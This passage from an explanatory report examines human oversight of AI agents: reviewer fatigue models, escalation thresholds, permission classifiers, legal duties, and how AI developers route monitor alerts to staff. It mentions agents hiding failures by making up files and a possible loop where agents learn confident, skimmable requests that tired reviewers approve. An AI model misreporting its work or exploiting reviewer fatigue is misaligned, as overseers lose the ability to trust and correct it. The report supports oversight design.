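Under this rule, a reviewer who is better than the AI and all her colleagues gets every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore give each reviewer a maximum workload. In their system, DeCCaF, one model estimates the chance that a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each fraud analyst would judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns cases in batches to minimise the expected cost of errors while keeping everyone within their limit. The company can change the limits as staff come and go without retraining the models.

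DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. The analysts' accuracy didn't depend on how many cases they had already reviewed.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy is constant. Its simulated reviewer becomes more accurate over her first few cases, then less accurate until she reaches a minimum. She recovers completely between sessions but not during one. The paper's system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent her and learns by trial and error when sending another is worthwhile.

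One test involved sorting images into 100 categories, in sessions of 200 images. The AI was right about 65% of the time. The simulated reviewers' accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100%, and could fall to between 40% and 50%. They were more accurate than the AI when fresh and less accurate when tired, which gave an advantage to a system that tracked their fatigue. FALCON did better than methods that ignored fatigue, but only on data with the decline built in. The simulated errors were also random, so a tired reviewer was no more likely to miss a subtle case than an obvious one.

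Neither system is ready to decide what an agent should escalate, because both learn from past cases with known answers. A bank often finds out which transactions were fraudulent, but reviewers may never agree on whether an agent's action was acceptable. The systems' underlying rule is still useful. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the permission classifier was far better than people at stopping plainly dangerous commands, so leaving those to a person clicking through prompts makes little sense. In real use, the classifier's misses mostly came from misreading what the user had agreed to, which the user knows better than any classifier. Asking the user "Did you want to overwrite the project's history?" is a better use of their attention than asking whether a command is safe.

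### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to agents' actions. In his simulation, the reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance that she catches a dangerous action. It depends on the number of cases she has reviewed, *ℓ*, and on her capacity, *C*:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, her reliability is down to 0.5 at the 50th case and reaches its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

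A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it, or because the guard escalates it and the reviewer misses it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the best balance for his 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Danger getting through if the guard escalates everything | Danger getting through at the best escalation rate | Best escalation rate |
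|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 cases | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 cases | 39% | 22% | 72% |

As Turan says, this result follows from a fatigue curve that he assumed without testing any people. He also labelled the actions himself, with only AI raters for comparison. The general direction is still believable, because if a guard can pick out some of the safest actions, leaving those out of review gives the reviewer more time for the others. This would help even if her time were the only limit and she never got tired.

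The 64% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, compared with 10 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions in the earlier example. The next table applies Turan's formula to that example, with a capacity of 25 and the flags for dangerous actions spread evenly through the day.

| Flags a day | Dangerous actions flagged, out of 10 | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
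| 509 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| 109 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 33 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

This reviewer does close to her best when the guard escalates about one action in 300, which gives her 33 flags a day. The guard catches fewer dangerous actions at that setting than when it raises 509 flags a day, but the reviewer stops almost three times as many.

The formula may be too optimistic about fresh reviewers. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and if real reviewers start that low, a better escalation rate can't help much. The number of cases may also be the wrong thing to measure, since Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients didn't accept fewer reminders. Turan wants to replace his assumed curve with one measured on real reviewers, but he knows of none for people reviewing agents' actions.

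Anyone who can trigger requests could also deliberately overload a reviewer, so a company should limit how many requests any one source can send.

### Design rules and the evidence for them

A limit on requests per reviewer is easy to justify, because beyond some number nobody can read them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends a separate limit for each level of risk. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Choosing the limit is much harder. The industrial target of about six alarms an hour comes largely from engineers' judgement, and it is meant for operators who also have to run a plant. A company could find its own limit by gradually increasing the load and noting when reviewers start to miss planted test cases.

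The evidence for ranking requests by severity comes mainly from a comparison of drug warnings at two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. Ranking fails when most requests get the top rank, as happened at Milford Haven, so a company needs strict criteria. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to software and sending people those that are irreversible or unfamiliar, or that affect outsiders. Reversibility is a good criterion because a company can often check it in advance, for instance by confirming that a backup exists. The highest rank should also change what the reviewer has to do. A hard stop makes sense for actions that almost nobody could need, such as deleting the live database and its backups.

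Reviewing a plan, or a group of related actions, takes fewer decisions than reviewing each command. Claude Code users reject plans thirteen times as often as commands, but nobody has shown that they catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. This suits work the reviewer can still undo. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The software should therefore ensure that an approved plan authorises only the actions it describes.

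The best direct evidence is for giving reviewers more context, because Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this on requests from agents. People who saw full details approved 33% of harmful requests, compared with 55% for people who saw a short description, but they took 39 seconds per request instead of 16. In an hour, a reviewer could read about 225 short descriptions or 92 full ones. At those error rates, reading full details stops more harmful requests only if the 92 that the guard chooses include more than two-thirds of the harmful ones among the 225. A guard that ranks requests reasonably well could do this, but with a poor guard, it may be better to check every request quickly. The comparison also assumes that people would be as careful when harmful requests were rare.

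Planted test cases are a good way to measure reviewers' performance, but the laboratory evidence that they improve it is weaker. A company can invent the cases or replay past near misses. If the right answer to an old case is unclear, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge it with plenty of time, then checking whether reviewers reach the same answer under their normal workload. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that employers might also use the results to rate staff, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

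Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour's rest, which supports rotating people who watch continuously. Rotation is less likely to bring a large benefit for people answering prompts, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Rotation may also do harm on a long task if the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already done.

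As the case of the 38½ tablets showed, a second reviewer helps only if she doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. She should therefore have information the first lacks, and should decide before she learns the first reviewer's answer. Because a second review doubles the work, it makes the most sense for irreversible actions.

When nobody answers a request, the system should usually refuse it and let the agent continue with other work. Automatically approving requests after a time limit would make the system least safe when reviewers are busiest. But refusal can also do harm. The hard stop in Strom's drug trial delayed treatment for four patients, and an agent that maintains a website may need to restart a failed server at night. A company should identify in advance which actions can't wait, and either authorise them or make sure someone is on call. This rule is based on weighing the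 harm of waiting against the harm of acting, as there is no good experimental evidence for it yet.

### One escalation path, with numbers

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A sandbox lets 9,300 run without review, and the other 700 are requests to run outside it. Suppose all 10 dangerous actions are among the 700, which is optimistic because an agent can damage files inside a sandbox too. A permission classifier then allows each request, refuses it or passes it to a person.

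| Decision on the 700 requests | Requests | Dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allows | 640 | 1 |
| Classifier refuses and tells the agent why | 20 | 6 |
| Classifier asks the user what she intended | 30 | 1 |
| Classifier asks a specialist on duty | 10 | 2 |

The users who set the tasks get the questions about what they intended. If 15 people are using agents that day, each gets two. The specialist gets requests that affect live systems, money or other people's data, along with two planted test cases. Her 12 requests take an hour at five minutes each. If she doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request goes to a deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer by the end of the day, the software rejects it.

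Without the classifier, people would review all 700 requests, which would take more than 23 hours at two minutes each. With it, they review 40 real requests, of which 7.5% are dangerous. Of the real requests the specialist reviews, 20% are dangerous, or a third if the test cases are included. These invented figures illustrate how sending different questions to different people can raise the share of requests that matter.

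In Yan's study, people blocked about 60% of excessive actions. At that rate, the company's reviewers would stop 1.8 of the three dangerous requests they receive, bringing the total stopped to 7.8 out of 10. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop 0.4, for a total of 6.4. The planted cases would help the company learn which rate is closer to its specialist's. At two planted cases a day, collecting 100 results would take about ten working weeks.

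The specialist also needs the power to act on what she finds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, take away its access to tools and reverse its actions. If she can only refuse requests one at a time, she can't do much about an agent that keeps trying variations of the same dangerous action.

### How agents differ from alarms

An agent can usually wait for a reviewer. A pilot has seconds to react to a terrain warning, and a patient whose heart has stopped has minutes, but a coding agent can stay paused overnight with little harm. Much of the evidence from cockpits and hospitals concerns slow responses, which matter less here than wrong approvals. Delay is still a problem, because a developer whose agent is idle has a reason to switch off the approval prompts.

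The reviewer may also know less about the situation than the agent. Air traffic controllers coped with many false alerts partly because they could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert. A person who answers an agent's request may not have read any of the files the agent has read. She may also be working outside her own field, like the experienced developer in Mitchell and colleagues' example who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The controllers' good results are therefore weak evidence that people can cope with many needless requests from agents.

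Unlike a heart monitor, an agent usually writes an explanation to accompany its request. The explanation can be wrong even if nobody designed the agent to mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by making up files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. They recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. The approval screen could also take important facts, such as an email's recipient and attachments, directly from the action. This removes one source of error, but the reviewer still has to work out what the facts mean.

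The person who approves an agent's action may also benefit from it. A salesperson who wants an agent to finish a customer list has little reason to refuse its request for more personal data, though much of the risk falls on the people the data describes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the person who approves from the person who benefits. That is hard for someone working alone, but a company can send any request that puts other people at risk to someone who gains nothing from approving it.

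Finally, developers can train an agent to ask differently, which could be an advantage because a bank can't retrain its compliance department within a week to write more useful reports. But the result depends on what the training rewards. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve requests that look confident and are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success. Training then produces more such requests, which people review even less carefully.

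The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed all of it. Developers could reduce the risk by training agents on carefully audited decisions instead of everyday approvals. Another of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions is to watch whether requests become more confidently worded or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

### Automated checks or support for human judgement

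Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue mainly by asking people less often. Their strongest argument is that people clicking through prompts catch few dangerous actions and that a classifier catches many more. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, only three requests reached the user.

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should put as much effort into supporting human judgement as into making agents more capable. They mainly argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate a task practise it less and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. They also get used to accepting fluent answers. The paper's remedies include having people decide before they see the agent's recommendation, say what evidence would change their minds, and regularly do the work without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding staff for how much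 they approve.

The evidence that skills decline varies in quality. It includes research on automation in other fields, developers' own accounts and an early study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study doesn't show that those people became worse at reviewing an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested their set of remedies on people overseeing agents, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

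One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are reasons adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or lead people to trust an agent more than they should, and that no screen design helps someone who has been reviewing for too long.

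The third objection is that better-aligned agents won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. They add that training on approvals from inattentive people could make agents worse. This is a good argument against relying on approvals alone, but it is weaker against training that uses independently checked results.

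The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues' list includes automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends human review for important live systems. They disagree mainly about the people who handle the few requests that remain. If a developer sees three requests in 10,000 actions, she has time to examine each one, but after a year she may no longer understand the system well enough to judge them. Bainbridge raised the same problem about plant operators in 1983.

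For plainly dangerous commands, the evidence favours automated checks. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case for decisions that depend on what someone wants or how much risk is acceptable, because a classifier can only guess at those. A company could use both approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for people to keep their skills up, but doesn't say how large a share.

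An experiment could test whether that practice is worth the time. One group of developers would regularly review routine actions or do some of the work themselves, while another would see only the rare requests that the classifier passed on. After six months, both groups would face the same planted dangerous requests. If the second group did as well as the first, companies would have less reason to spend time on the practice.

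### Legal duties and expert guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can interrupt them and disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers should also know about automation bias. An amendment postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 won't apply to a coding agent unless its use counts as high-risk.

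A company could give a reviewer a stop button and a training course and still send her 500 requests a day. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do, but do little to address whether they can realistically do it for each decision.

Many policies let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the final decision. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that if people can't provide that oversight, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws. A government might then adopt a system that it would have rejected without the promise of human review.

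Green was writing about government decisions, but the same thing could happen with agents. A company might give an agent access to customers' bank accounts because an employee approves each payment, even if she has never caught a planted error. Green's argument suggests that a company relying on human review to justify a risky use should have to show that its reviewers catch errors at their normal workload, though it doesn't show that such review is useless.

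After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of researchers, AI companies and government institutes concluded that it becomes impossible for people to approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They recommended requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour or a limit set by the user.

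The group also recommended requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. But a clean record can be misleading when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a dangerous one. A company that relaxed its controls after such a record would often be relying on luck. Planted situations that tempt the agent to exceed its authority would provide more information, if they resemble real work.

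### How many monitoring alerts developers' staff review

AI companies face the same problem with the agents they use internally. Separate AI models, called monitors, read transcripts of the agents' work and pass suspicious ones to staff. Most of the information on this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The research organisation GovAI knew of no other company that had published any when it wrote *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

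OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of transcripts, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts for staff to review, according to SecurityBrief. That is about seven a day, and fewer than one transcript in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

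Seven alerts a day shouldn't overwhelm a security team, since even at half an hour each they would take one person three and a half hours. The number of dangerous transcripts that never reached the team matters more. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything employees had reported separately. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. If the monitors flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 80% of those, and staff recognised 70% of the attacks that reached them, the whole process would catch about half.

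GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach a human reviewer and the share of those that reviewers escalate. The last figure would measure reviewers' performance, much as threat image projection does at airports. GovAI also wants companies to use realistic attacks and report how long detection takes. OpenAI said it sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop an agent that is slowly altering research results, but the intruder in the Illinois database had downloaded three files within two minutes.

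These figures would still not show how many alerts each reviewer handles or how many are false. Two companies could report the same detection rate even if one gave each reviewer seven alerts a day and the other gave each 200. The second company's rate might fall much further if its agents' work doubled, so outsiders would also need to know the reviewers' workload during each company's tests.
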